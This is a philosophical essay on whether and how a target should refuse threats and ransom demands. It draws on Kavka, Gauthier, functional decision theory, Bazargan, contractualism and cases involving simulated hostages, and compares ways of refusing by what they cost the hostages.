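Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, found a similar conflict in nuclear strategy. Suppose a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since its rival would discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that forming the intention would still be right. This contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. He thinks the principle seems obvious because intentions usually matter only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the intended act never takes place.

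For a consequentialist, refusing a threat has the same structure as Kavka's case, even though Kavka's nation would itself kill innocent people and a target who refuses lets a threatener harm them. It may be right to intend to refuse a threat even if refusing would be wrong once somebody made it. Kavka's argument assumes that preventing great harm and serious injustice takes priority over other moral considerations, so it applies best to very large threats. It also assumes that bluffing won't work. A government that secretly pays ransoms can fool the public for years, but the kidnapper who receives the money knows the truth and can tell others.

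Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention. An agent can rationally intend an act only if it sees sufficient reason to do it, and this agent already knows that it will have conclusive reasons not to. Kavka describes such a person as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". Similarly, the act consequentialist with ten years ahead can see that a firm intention to refuse would save 1,200 units of loss, but it can't form one because it expects to have better reason to yield. Kavka's third paradox is that it may be right for such an agent to try to corrupt itself. A target, for example, might try to care less about the hostages.

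Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, considers two ways out of the conflict. Anthony Kenny holds that even forming the intention is wrong, while David Gauthier holds that carrying it out is right. Lewis also points out that forming a deterrent intention may be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a high risk or a low chance of success. Many real refusal policies may be wrong to adopt for these reasons. A policy that prevented only a third of threats would not present Kavka's paradox in the small-demand case, because adopting it would have been a mistake.

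On Gauthier's view, as MacIntosh (1992) explains in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, an intention is rational if adopting it best served the agent's aims, and an act is rational if it carries out a rational intention. A target who was right to adopt a refusal policy would therefore act rationally in refusing, even at an expected loss of 800. Mark Vorobej objects that once an attack has happened, intending to do nothing best serves the agent's aims, so retaliation is irrational, and so was intending it. Gauthier can answer that the time to judge an intention is when the agent adopts it. But in Parfit's coconut case, the slave had an excellent reason to become someone who ignores threats, and it is hard to believe that this made his last refusal sensible.

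Gauthier later narrowed his theory. According to a later paper by MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 account covered both threats and assurances (such as a promise to return a favour), while his 1994 account covered only assurances. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier acknowledges that his argument "sometimes departs significantly from" his earlier work. Someone who keeps a promise to return a favour may still be better off than if neither person had promised anything, but someone who carries out a failed threat is usually worse off than if they had never made it.

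It is unclear whether a refusal policy would pass this kind of test. In the worked example, a target that has refused for five years has avoided about 1,000 units of loss. If a threat then arrives and refusing it loses 800, the target is still better off than if it had never adopted the policy. If the threat arrives after one year, the target has avoided only about 200 and is worse off. The test would make the hostages' fate depend on how many years the target had gone without a threat. That number may matter to a target assessing its own plans, but it does not affect how much good yielding would do now.

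MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change its preferences beforehand so that it wants retaliation for its own sake, but only against attackers whom its readiness to retaliate would have deterred. A target could similarly refuse threateners whose decision to threaten depends on its policy, and yield to those who would have made the threat anyway. This would spare some hostages without weakening deterrence, provided that the target could tell the two kinds of threatener apart and nobody could convincingly pretend to be undeterrable.

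### Policy-based decision theories

Some decision theorists think that refusing is right, not merely excusable, even after the threat is made. On causal decision theory, an agent compares what would happen if it performed each available act. When the hostages are already captive, refusing can't affect whether the threatener takes them. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents functional decision theory, on which agents ask which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome. If a threatener predicts the target's response by working out what that function will output, the output determines both the prediction and the response. Updateless decision theory leads to a similar result, because an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it learns anything about its situation and follows that policy whatever it learns.

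Neither theory implies that a target should refuse every threat. Suppose that a threatener predicts the target's response with 99 per cent accuracy and makes a threat only if it expects the target to yield. A refuser then loses 8 on average (a 1 per cent chance of losing 800), and a yielder loses 49.5 (a 99 per cent chance of losing 50). A follower of functional decision theory would refuse, even when a mistaken prediction has led to a threat. If the threatener is only 90 per cent accurate, a refuser loses 80 on average and a yielder loses 45, so the same agent would yield. Refusal is the better policy when accuracy is above about 94 per cent.

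In a comment on Freeman's story about the aliens, Vladimir Nesov argues that the decision depends on how surrendering or refusing affects the probability that the aliens would have issued the ultimatum. If it has no effect, humanity should surrender. If the aliens would have been sufficiently less likely to threaten people who refuse, humanity should refuse. The story doesn't include this information, and Thud goes back to sleep without considering the question. Nesov thinks the story's focus on whether Thud cares about simulations is misleading, and he recommends looking for other responses that might influence the aliens. If torture is ten times as bad as death, surrender does a thousandth as much harm as letting the torture continue, so a policy of refusal would have to prevent more than 99.9 per cent of such ultimatums to do less harm overall.

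In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but fallible predictor, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. A follower of functional decision theory would refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," because this victim has already received the demand.

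Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. Defenders of functional decision theory say that its followers do better, but Schwarz points out that this depends on the comparison. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better, while those who refuse may do better over a whole lifetime because they face less blackmail. An engineer designing an agent might reasonably choose one that refuses, although this depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might punish agents that follow functional decision theory. Schwarz also objects that the theory requires agents to suppose that a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, without explaining how to work out what would follow.

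*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, calls several of these criticisms unfair or mistaken. One comment on the post dismisses cases in which another theory does better only in worlds with zero probability. That objection doesn't apply to Schwarz's example, because he says that his blackmailer can make mistakes. Another common reply is that if the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them, the victim may be the simulation, and refusing may prevent the real threat. In the small-demand case, this argument favours refusal only if the victim is more than 93.75 per cent sure of being the simulation, and few people threatened by an ordinary kidnapper could honestly claim to be that sure.

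### When the loss falls on someone else

Schwarz's victim bears the whole loss from refusing to pay the dollar. One may think the refusal foolish and still admire someone who accepts ruin to stay consistent. In a hostage case, the target of the threat benefits from being consistent, but the hostages suffer for it. An impartial consequentialist will say that this makes no difference to the total harm, because 800 units of harm are equally bad whoever suffers them. But decision theories are about how well an agent achieves its own aims, and those aims may not include the hostages' full interests.

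Suppose a government counts a foreign hostage's suffering at a tenth of its true weight, and threateners predict its response with 80 per cent accuracy. By the government's own measure, refusing loses an average of 16 units and yielding loses 40, so a policy-based theory favours refusing. If the hostage's suffering is given full weight, refusing loses 160 and yielding still loses 40. The government might therefore reason correctly from its own aims and cause four times as much harm as it would by yielding. Evidence that refusing serves a government's own aims is not evidence that it is better for hostages.

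It also matters whether potential hostages benefit from the policy. In the worked example, a yielder's hostages suffer nothing, so refusal only exposes hostages to an expected 800 units of harm over ten years. The savings go to the target and to anyone whom its payments would have harmed. If captivity itself causes 100 units of harm, the forty kidnappings that a yielder attracts would cause hostages 4,000 units. A refuser's single kidnapping would cause 800, or slightly more if captivity also harms hostages whose captors back down. Travellers who didn't know which of them would be kidnapped might then prefer their government to refuse. Created hostages could never have agreed to such a policy in advance, because they exist only if deterrence fails.

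Parfit distinguishes between governments and individuals. He finds it plausible that governments should not give in to threats, because giving in would expose them to more threats. But he imagines a criminal who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets the criminal film him in an obscene act. The criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into committing minor crimes. Parfit thinks the father should agree, even though he will then often act wrongly, because it would be worse to refuse knowing that his children would be killed.

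Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, raises an objection that bears on all these attempts to justify a refusal by the success of a wider policy. She discusses police who shoot fleeing suspects on the ground that this makes later suspects less likely to run. In her view, this rationale makes an example of the person shot but does not justify shooting him. The police do the shooting themselves, whereas a target who refuses a demand only fails to prevent what the threatener does. But the suspect at least heard a warning and could have stopped, while nothing a hostage does can satisfy the threatener's demand.

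## Testing refusal against duties to the hostages

If the target of a threat refuses to save a hostage, she can ask what the target owed her personally, apart from any good the refusal did for other people. A strict consequentialist can answer only by citing the refusal's total effect on everyone, while a deontologist may think the target owed her more. Whether refusal breaks a duty to the hostage depends a good deal on what the threatener demands.

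### When the demand is to kill someone

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a botanist called Jim, who arrives in a South American town just as an army captain is about to execute twenty villagers. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free; otherwise the captain will kill all twenty.

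Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot, but he objects to utilitarians who find this obvious. They find it obvious because they hold people as responsible for deaths they fail to prevent as for deaths they cause. Williams thinks that what Jim should do depends partly on who would do the killing, which would be Jim if he accepted and the captain if he declined.

Jim's position is easier than most targets'. The captain had decided on the executions before Jim arrived, so declining the offer would deter nobody. Whoever Jim shoots would have died anyway. If he picks at random, accepting raises each villager's chance of survival from zero to 95 per cent. In Williams's version, the villagers beg him to accept.

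In a harder case from Bazargan, a villain will kill fifty innocent hostages unless the target kills one innocent person the villain holds a grudge against. She is in no danger if the target refuses, so the target can't tell her that she would have died anyway. Bazargan's other cases vary who does the harm.

| Case | What the villain wants | What happens if the target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostages | Target kills the villain's enemy | Villain kills fifty hostages |
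| Bank robbery | Target lets the villain rob a bank | Villain kills a dozen hostages |
| Human shield | Target lets the villain kill her enemy | Target shoots the villain through three children, killing them |
| Alley | Target throws a bomb away from thirty children, and it kills the villain's enemy | The villain's bomb kills the children |

In each case, the villain makes it impossible to prevent both harms so that the target will choose the lesser one. Bazargan counts all four as moral coercion, even though the villain makes no threat in the shield and alley cases. A constraint against killing favours refusal when the target would have to kill the villain's enemy, but it favours compliance in the shield case, where refusing means shooting children.

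Bazargan also tries to explain the common feeling that yielding lets evil succeed. Suppose the bomb in the alley is left over from a war and rolls off a roof by accident. The target can still save thirty children only by throwing it towards one innocent person. Bazargan thinks deontologists' usual leniency towards merely foreseen killings is appropriate here, but not when the villain threw the bomb. In that case the villain aimed at the innocent person's death and helped to cause it, so the target should give it as much weight as an intentional killing.

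One objection, which Bazargan associates with Thomas Nagel, is that each person has a special reason not to intend harm but no special reason to prevent harms that others intend. Bazargan replies by comparing two otherwise identical worlds, one where people respect constraints against intending harm and one where they violate them. It would be odd to have no reason to prefer the first. But this reply also seems to strengthen the case for saving the hostages. If intentional killings are worse than accidental deaths whoever commits them, the target has an especially strong reason to stop the villain from killing fifty people. Bazargan gives the extra weight only to harms that the target commits, arguing that an omission is not properly a cause, but the comparison of worlds doesn't depend on who causes the harm.

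The target can also complain that the villain turns her moral aims against her and takes unfair advantage of her respect for rules that the villain breaks. Moral coercion can also trap her more completely than a mugging would. A mugging victim is morally free to refuse even when she has every reason to hand over her wallet, but a target with decisive moral reasons to yield is not. Bazargan concludes that the target may give some extra weight to the reasons against yielding, enough to permit refusal when the two options are nearly equally bad. This limited prerogative can't justify letting a hostage die to avoid paying a small ransom.

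Some deontologists hold that killing an innocent person is wrong however many lives it would save. Bazargan notes that moral coercion is largely ineffective against them. A villain who knows this gains nothing by demanding that they kill, so the prohibition deters such demands even though nobody adopts it for that purpose. But the villain could try to get around it by saying, "Kill one person now, or I will put you in a position where you have to kill ten." Someone who wants to kill as few people as possible over her lifetime might then comply, while someone concerned only with what she does now would still refuse.

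Bazargan adds that even if the target ought to kill the villain's enemy, she wrongs the enemy by doing so. The enemy may defend herself, and her family may demand compensation from the target if they can't reach the villain. Coercion does not in itself make the target any less responsible than she would be if an accident had left her with the same options. The same applies when the target only allows a harm, so the threatener's guilt doesn't by itself cancel the target's duty to help the hostages.

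### When the demand is for money

If the threatener wants only money, paying does not necessarily wrong anyone, and the duty to rescue favours paying. *Paying ransom for hostages is sometimes the right thing to do*, a 2014 essay in The Conversation, argues that a parent who could free a kidnapped child for a modest sum must surely pay, even if this encourages kidnappers. A state also has a duty of care towards its citizens, so it should presumably pay too unless there is a good reason not to. In the essay, good reasons include a very high price, serious doubt that the captors will release anyone, and a hostage who entered a dangerous region against official advice. The state's duty is stronger if it sent the hostage there.

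Howard (2017), in *Kidnapped*, reaches a less favourable conclusion about paying terrorists. He argues that a state's duty to protect its citizens from murder gives it an obligation to pay, though other considerations can defeat that obligation. He doesn't think the risk of encouraging future kidnappings is enough to defeat it. He is more worried about complicity, because a state that pays helps to fund the terrorists' other injustices. He concludes that this makes paying wrong unless the state can offset its contribution.

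Giving so little weight to future kidnappings and so much to what the money buys may seem strange, since both harm innocent people. One possible defence is that a ransom gives future kidnappers a reason to act, but gives the group that receives it the means to do harm. Bazargan similarly distinguishes between enabling a harm, by giving someone the means to commit it, and merely allowing it. In practice a ransom often provides both the reason and the means, since a group can spend it on the next kidnapping.

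The cost to the payer and the benefit to the hostage-taker can also differ greatly. Blake, in *Paying for hostages' release involves moral risks*, discusses a deal in which the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian funds in return for five prisoners. That is $1.2 billion per prisoner, far more than a state would be expected to spend, according to The Conversation's essay. But the money was already Iran's, so the main moral cost was what Iran might do with it. Blake says a state that pays must do what it can to limit the resulting harm, including by making future hostage-taking harder.

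It is hard to offset the harm from a ransom in a way that satisfies a deontologist. Suppose a ransom pays for an attack on one village, and the state spends an equal sum protecting another. The total number of deaths may stay the same, but the protection does nothing for the people in the first village. The state would have a better answer if it protected everyone the group was likely to attack, so that the payment and the protection together left nobody in greater danger.

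Howard's argument concerns citizens, and a created hostage may not be a citizen of any country. Still, most people accept a weaker duty to rescue strangers when the sacrifice is moderate. When Alice creates minds to extort money from Bob, complicity gives him a reason to refuse if she will spend the money on creating more hostages, but not if she will spend it on something harmless.

### Whether refusal uses the hostages as a means

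Critics often object that refusal policies sacrifice the present hostage to protect other people. Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and letting a hostage die to deter kidnappers seems to do that.

The usual reply is that the threatener, not the refuser, uses the hostage as a means, because the refuser's plan doesn't require any harm to the hostage. A surgeon who kills a patient to give his organs to five others needs the patient's body, so the plan fails if the patient runs away. A government that refuses a ransom loses nothing if the hostage escapes. The Home Office's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill Factsheet* states that Britain refuses to pay terrorists because ransoms fund terrorism and encourage further kidnaps. Withholding the money helps prevent both, whether the hostage lives or dies.

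I find this reply mostly convincing, but it depends on how the target refuses. A refusal that ends in a death may do more for the target's reputation than one that ends in an escape, because it proves that the target will let a hostage die rather than give in. A target who wanted the death for this reason would be using the hostage. One test is whether the target would accept a safe release that required nothing of the target and that no other threatener would hear about. A target who only wants to avoid rewarding threats would gladly accept it.

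Refusal can also go beyond allowing harm. Stopping someone from throwing a rope to a drowning man is much closer to killing him than failing to throw one yourself, and a government that forbids relatives to pay does something similar. *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations* (Finkelstein, 2016) mentions Luke Somers, an American who died in Yemen alongside a South African hostage, hours before their captors were due to release them. Their families had negotiated the release, supposedly without the State Department's knowledge, because they feared that the government would interfere. A government needs a stronger justification for blocking such a deal than for declining to contribute to one.

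Howdle (2021), in *The Poland-Belarus Border Crisis*, describes another case that is hard to classify. Belarus had encouraged thousands of migrants to travel to its border with Poland, apparently in revenge for European sanctions. It then would not let them leave a freezing forest. Admitting the migrants would reward the tactic. Howdle thinks Poland could justify refusing if admitting them would lead to more such crises and more suffering overall. But if Polish guards physically kept people in the cold, Poland would be doing more than declining to help, and a deontologist would not accept that solely because it reduced total suffering.

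Besides refusing, Thud squeezes one of the aliens' spheres until it collapses, before Fred has told him what is on it. If the trillion copies were spread evenly over the 2,376 spheres, this one was running about 421 million people. Thud may have killed them all, although if Fred is right about torture, killing them may also have benefited them.

A refusal that only allows harm may still be wrong. Philippa Foot's example of a scarce drug helps to show when it isn't. One patient needs the whole supply to survive, while five others need a fifth each. A doctor who saves the five allows the one to die but doesn't use him, and most people think this is permissible. A government that refuses to pay a ransom in order to protect future travellers could compare itself to the doctor, if it had good evidence that they would benefit. The comparison fits less well with created hostages. In a matching version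 of Foot's case, refusing to treat the one patient would prevent the birth of five people with the disease, rather than save five existing patients.

### What travellers could accept beforehand

A refusal policy might still be fair to the hostages it fails if they would have agreed to it before anyone was captured. Contractualism offers a way to test this. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it is permitted by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and the theory compares their objections one by one instead of adding them up. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Nobody with a headache has as strong an objection as Ann, so she should be saved.

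Contractualists disagree about what to compare when nobody knows who will suffer. *Ex post* contractualists look at the outcome for whoever ends up worst off. *Ex ante* contractualists look at people's prospects beforehand, and discount each possible harm by its improbability. Scanlon originally took the *ex post* approach. According to Rüger, he later changed his position and credited work by Johann Frick, who defends the *ex ante* approach.

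In Frick's main example, a million children will die of a virus unless vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, to use Rüger's figures, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. The *ex ante* view therefore favours the risky vaccine. A doctor could tell even the parents of a child who died that the risky vaccine had been in the child's best interest. The *ex post* view favours the safe vaccine, because about a thousand children will die if the risky one is used, and each of them has a stronger objection than a child left with a paralysed leg.

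A ransom policy can present the same choice. Suppose a country has a million travellers. If it pays ransoms, kidnappers take a thousand of them and release them all. If it refuses, kidnappers take ten and kill them all. Refusal gives every traveller better prospects as long as death is less than a hundred times as bad as being kidnapped. The *ex post* view would still favour paying, because no released captive has as strong an objection as someone who dies. These two forms of contractualism give different answers to The Spectator's question of whether it can be right to let someone die to spare a greater number of people the lesser trauma of a kidnapping.

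On less generous assumptions about deterrence, travellers would probably reject refusal too. In the rough comparison from the kidnapping record, refusal prevented 87 kidnappings but left 39 more people unrecovered. If the policies explain the whole difference, a traveller weighing just those risks should prefer refusal only if being kidnapped is at least 45 per cent as bad as dying. She might still favour refusal to avoid funding attacks, but that depends on whom the attacks would harm.

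Finkelstein considers what people would choose for a new society if they didn't know whether they would become hostages. In her first case, kidnappers nearly always release hostages if paid and kill them if not, and a consistent ban on negotiating would deter almost all kidnappings. A utilitarian would probably support the ban. Finkelstein thinks a person choosing for herself might not, because she would want to keep the ability to buy her way out of a terrible situation, however unlikely. This would make sense if she were especially averse to the worst outcomes, or if she expected to travel to dangerous places more than others. Otherwise, a ban that lowered everyone's risk of death would be good for her too.

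Finkelstein also suggests that states could deter kidnappers with harsher penalties and leave families free to negotiate. But in her example the police are weak and prosecutions are rare. If kidnappers face a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment, even a severe penalty may not deter them much.

### The known captive and the unknown ones

Once kidnappers have taken someone, a target that refuses their demands has to justify its refusal to a hostage whose prospects are now terrible. Frick's "decomposition test" is for policies that unfold in stages. As Zameska (2025) describes it in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, the test is based on how risks fall at the moment of choice, whatever they were earlier. At that moment, refusing may mean near-certain death for the hostage, while paying may add a tiny risk to each of a million travellers. The hostage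 has by far the strongest objection. Frick's view could therefore permit a government to adopt a refusal policy but forbid it to carry the policy out, unless the refusal were automatic and left no later choice.

Rüger thinks it is a mistake to let so much depend on knowing who the victim is. In one example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The target of his threat must choose whether he fires at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will divert the bullets but leave the occupants injured, reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the target refuses to choose, all 26 die. When everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, the target should save her on both forms of contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if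 he fires at the others. On the *ex ante* view, the target should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box.

Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter, and concludes that contractualists should adopt an amended *ex post* view. The same reasoning would count against a government that justified refusal by saying it didn't know whom kidnappers would take. Defenders of the *ex ante* view can reply that every hostage in the opaque boxes would want the target to take the gamble. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen finds problems with both views and proposes counting both the risks people live under and the harms they suffer. Travellers' risk of being kidnapped would then count, but it would have to be a heavy burden to outweigh a captive's death.

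Blake reports the contrasting view of the medical ethicist Dan Brock, who sees no moral difference between the death of a known person and a statistical death in the future. On this view, the captive's face and name give the government no extra reason to pay. MercatorNet's *Is it ethical to pay ransoms?* suggests that identity does matter, because refusing to rescue a known person because of the cost damages respect for human life in a way that neglecting a railway crossing does not. But it adds that refusing a ransom differs from abandoning a lost sailor, since refusal is meant to protect other lives. Norman Daniels, in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), argues that reasonable people disagree about how far to favour identified victims. If so, a government can't simply dismiss a captive's claim as sentimental, though the claim may not settle whether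 to pay.

Zameska offers a more precise reason to favour some victims. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Both acts are equally likely to kill someone, but only the gun is certain to put an actual person at risk. On Zameska's view, contractualism requires people to justify their acts to actual individuals, so one should destroy the box, because firing the gun to spare it risks harming a real person for the sake of nobody.

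This doesn't always favour the present captive over future ones. The captive's claim is stronger when there is less evidence that refusing to pay deters kidnappers. If paying will almost certainly lead to more kidnappings, there will be real victims, even though nobody yet knows who they are. If one payment might make no difference to anyone, the captive is like the person in front of the gun, and the future victims are like the possible occupant of the box.

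Zameska acknowledges that the argument may justify too much. If there were a one-in-six chance that the box contained a hundred people, the same reasoning would seem to require destroying it to spare one person a one-in-six risk of death. Zameska says this is because contractualism does not allow adding up different people's claims, and accepts that this may count against the theory.

### Whether a refuser can justify itself to created hostages

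A policy of refusing threats may have benefited a captured traveller by making her capture less likely, even though it now leaves her in danger. A created hostage could not have benefited in this way because she had no life before she was a hostage.

The earlier target attracts forty threats in ten years if it yields and one if it refuses. Suppose each threatener creates a thousand hostages, who suffer a tenth of the full harm even if the target yields and have an 80 per cent chance of suffering all of it if the target refuses.

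| Policy | Hostages who ever exist | Expected harm to each | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 40,000 | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| Refuse | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 |

Refusal reduces total suffering by four-fifths. But each of the thousand hostages who exist under the refusal policy would suffer much less if the target yielded. Telling them that they probably would never have existed otherwise doesn't give them a reason to accept their treatment.

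A defender of refusal might ask what the hostages would have chosen before they knew whether they would exist. If 40,000 possible people were waiting to find out, refusal would give each a one-in-forty chance of existing and therefore an expected harm of 0.02, compared with 0.1 if the target yields. They should prefer refusal if never existing is no worse for them than existing without suffering. But if they would have good lives after their release, they might reasonably accept the higher expected harm and prefer a target who yields.

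The argument succeeds only if a contractualist owes a justification to merely possible people, which Zameska denies. Contractualism considers the objections that people would have in different positions, but a position that nobody occupies gives rise to no moral claim. Scanlon's theory also rules out reasons that don't belong to anyone in particular, such as that a world with fewer tortured minds is better. So the target can't count the 39,000 hostages who never exist as people who benefited from its refusal.

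They would matter if the target yielded, because they would then exist and have a complaint about the harm they suffered before release. But each would have a weaker complaint than someone who suffered the full harm, and under contractualism, forty thousand weaker complaints don't outweigh a stronger one. The result changes if yielding does little for the hostages. If the threatener tortures them almost as badly after payment, refusal leaves them only slightly worse off, and the target can tell them truthfully that yielding would not have saved them.

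The target could also justify refusing without appealing to the hostages' earlier chances of existing. It could say that yielding would have required it to kill someone, funded worse crimes, or demanded a greater sacrifice than anyone can reasonably ask. A captured traveller might accept the same reasons. If Alice demands a modest sum for something harmless, none of these reasons applies, and Bob would have to tell the hostages she created that he let them suffer because other hostages might otherwise have existed. A consequentialist may find that sufficient, but I doubt that a contractualist can.

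All this assumes that the hostages are the kind of beings to whom people owe justifications. Accurate copies of human minds would qualify if they are conscious. It is less clear whether Alice's animals would, since Zameska grounds the relationship in a shared capacity for rational agency.

### How many hostages would override a constraint

Many deontologists accept a constraint against killing but think it can be overridden when enough is at stake. This view, called threshold deontology, can permit killing one innocent person to save a million. Its supporters usually don't claim to know exactly where the threshold lies, and critics object that any particular number would be arbitrary.

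If there are a hundred copies for each citizen and torture is ten times as bad as death, each killing that the aliens demand would prevent as much harm as a thousand deaths. A threshold of fifty lives for one would permit the target to kill in Bazargan's hostage case. It would therefore also permit surrender to the aliens, provided the copies count separately and the aliens keep their word. With a threshold of ten thousand, Thud could refuse, but the aliens would reach that threshold by making ten trillion copies instead of one trillion.

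A threatener who knows a target's threshold and can easily copy hostages will add more until the threat exceeds that threshold. This is a more serious problem than the threshold's arbitrariness, and it doesn't arise with natural dangers such as floods, which don't get bigger because engineers publish the height of a levee.

For a contractualist who compares individuals one by one, the number of copies doesn't matter. If torture is worse than death, a single copy has a stronger objection to refusal than any citizen has to surrender. The theory would then seem to require ten billion deaths to save one copy from torture. Contractualists could avoid this by saying that anyone may reasonably reject a principle that permits her own government to kill her for someone else's benefit. That would restore a constraint against killing, and they would again have to decide whether enough copies could override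 it.

A threshold deontologist could keep the threshold for floods and epidemics but refuse to kill anyone in response to a threat, however large. This would remove the incentive to add hostages. The target could still spend money or take risks to save the hostages, so refusing to kill for them isn't the same as disregarding them. But a hostage could object that the target would have counted her life toward the threshold if a flood had endangered it. The deontologist would have to reply that counting it here leads to more hostages, which is the argument from deterrence again.

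Large numbers of hostages also weaken a target's permission to refuse when yielding would kill nobody. Most deontologists think people may keep some of their resources for themselves, even if giving them away would save a stranger. But suppose the aliens wanted half of everyone's income instead of their lives. Each citizen would be giving up that money to spare a hundred people endless torture, and it is hard to believe that the cost alone would make refusing permissible. To justify refusing, Thud would need good evidence that paying would lead to further threats, or that the aliens would use the money for something worse.

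## Choosing a form of refusal that costs the hostages least

A target who refuses a demand can look for another way to free the hostages, or can do nothing more to help them. Even if refusing is sometimes right, it matters which kind of refuser the target becomes, and whether the target could redirect the threat towards something that can't suffer.

### Five designs facing one threat

Suppose Alice creates a thousand simulated people and threatens to torture them unless Bob pays her 50 units. The torture would do 1,000 units of harm, one to each hostage, and would cost Alice 5 units. Bob believes she will do it if he refuses.

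Bob might refuse threats as a policy while still caring fully about the hostages. He might instead disregard their suffering, or discount it to a twenty-fifth of its weight, so that 1,000 units count as 40 and aren't worth a payment of 50. He could also limit how bad he counts any outcome as being, here to 400 units worse than the present. Or he might adopt a surrogate goal, such as preventing anybody from making a platinum sphere, and care about that exactly as much as he cares about preventing the torture.

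We can compare these designs by asking whether Bob would free the hostages if it cost him nothing and gave Alice nothing.

| Bob's design | What Alice gains | If she carries out the threat | Would Bob free the hostages at no cost? | Most he would spend on a sure rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with full concern | Nothing | 1,000 units of suffering | Yes | 1,000 |
| Discounting, at 1/25 | Nothing, but 50 if she creates more than 1,250 hostages | 1,000 units of suffering | Yes | 40 |
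| Disregard | Nothing, however many she creates | 1,000 units of suffering | Indifferent | 0 |
| Cap, at 400 | 50, or up to 400 if she asks for more | 1,000 units of suffering, though 400 would have put as much pressure on Bob | Yes, if he can free enough of them | 400 |
| Surrogate goal | 50, as if Bob had never changed | A platinum sphere | Yes | 1,000 |

A caring refuser, a discounter and a disregarder all turn Alice down, and the hostages suffer equally if she carries out the threat. Only what Bob does besides refusing separates these three. (A caring refuser could also yield at random, but with costs as low as Alice's this would save fewer than one group of hostages in ten.)

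### Rescue and prevention

Suppose a raid on Alice's computers would do Bob 30 units of harm and have an even chance of freeing all the hostages. A caring refuser values that chance at 500 and carries out the raid. The discounter values it at 20 and doesn't, though he would if the raid did him only 10 units of harm. The disregarder has nothing against the hostages, but he gives no weight to freeing them, so even the slightest inconvenience is enough to stop him.

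Disregarding the hostages' suffering also removes the reason to prevent such threats. In Freeman's story, the aliens get the brain scans because somebody sent them over an unencrypted wireless link. People who care about the copies would encrypt the next set of scans. But if only extortionists were likely to be listening, people who disregard suffering used as leverage would have no reason to encrypt them. They would also see nothing wrong with selling Alice her computers.

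Suppose Alice uses the same hostages to pressure Carol, who cares about them. Their suffering is still leverage, so Bob ignores it and won't help, even though ignoring it doesn't protect him from threats. He could instead ignore only suffering meant to pressure him. He could then help the hostages used against Carol, but he would still abandon those used against him. He can also mistake a sadist for an extortionist and so ignore the sadist's victims.

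Caring about the hostages can even strengthen deterrence, because it can lead Bob to mount raids for their sake, which a disregarder would never do. If Alice gains 50 when Bob pays and loses 5 when she carries out the threat, threatening him is unprofitable as long as he pays less than about 9 per cent of the time. If she also loses an average of 20 per threat to his raids, whether or not he pays, the figure rises to about 45 per cent. She could then seriously doubt his resolve and still do better by leaving him alone.

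A refuser who cares about the hostages can be exploited, because someone who offers to smuggle them out for a fee may be working for Alice, and the fee would then be a ransom. Bob's policy therefore has to cover payments for rescue as well as payments to Alice.

### The case for changing values all the same

If Bob cares about the hostages, he has to keep refusing while watching a video of the torture. He may break, or Alice may think he will, and if she loses very little by making a threat, even a slight doubt about his resolve can make it worthwhile. If Bob truly doesn't care, he isn't tempted to give in, and Alice has nothing to exploit. Someone who expected their resolve to fail might therefore want to change their values, at least for as long as the danger lasts, much as the father in Parfit's example does by taking the drug.

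Readers of Freeman's story have replied that this wouldn't necessarily stop the aliens, who would still suspect that humanity secretly cared and would lose almost nothing by trying. This seems right to me, and it makes disregard look considerably worse. Alice's doubts about whether Bob has stopped caring weaken deterrence as much as her doubts about whether he will refuse. If she can inspect his values, she can probably inspect his policy too. Some threats will still be made in either case, and if Bob has stopped caring, the hostages will then depend on someone who has no interest in rescuing them.

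Another reply is that Fred may have blamed the wrong assumption. He is in trouble because he assumes both that the copies' suffering matters and that he should give in whenever doing so reduces total suffering. Dropping either assumption would get him out of the camps. One reader asks why the concern for distant strangers should be considered crazy, rather than the decision rule under which Fred must surrender to extortion. If a better rule can justify refusal, he can keep his concern for the copies.

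The argument for dropping the concern also applies far too widely. The aliens could kidnap nine-tenths of humanity and order the rest to kill themselves, without using any simulations. They could also threaten China, and only people who cared about China would be vulnerable. Another reader points out that a rock has no problems because it cares about nothing, and by the same argument people would be safest if they valued nothing.

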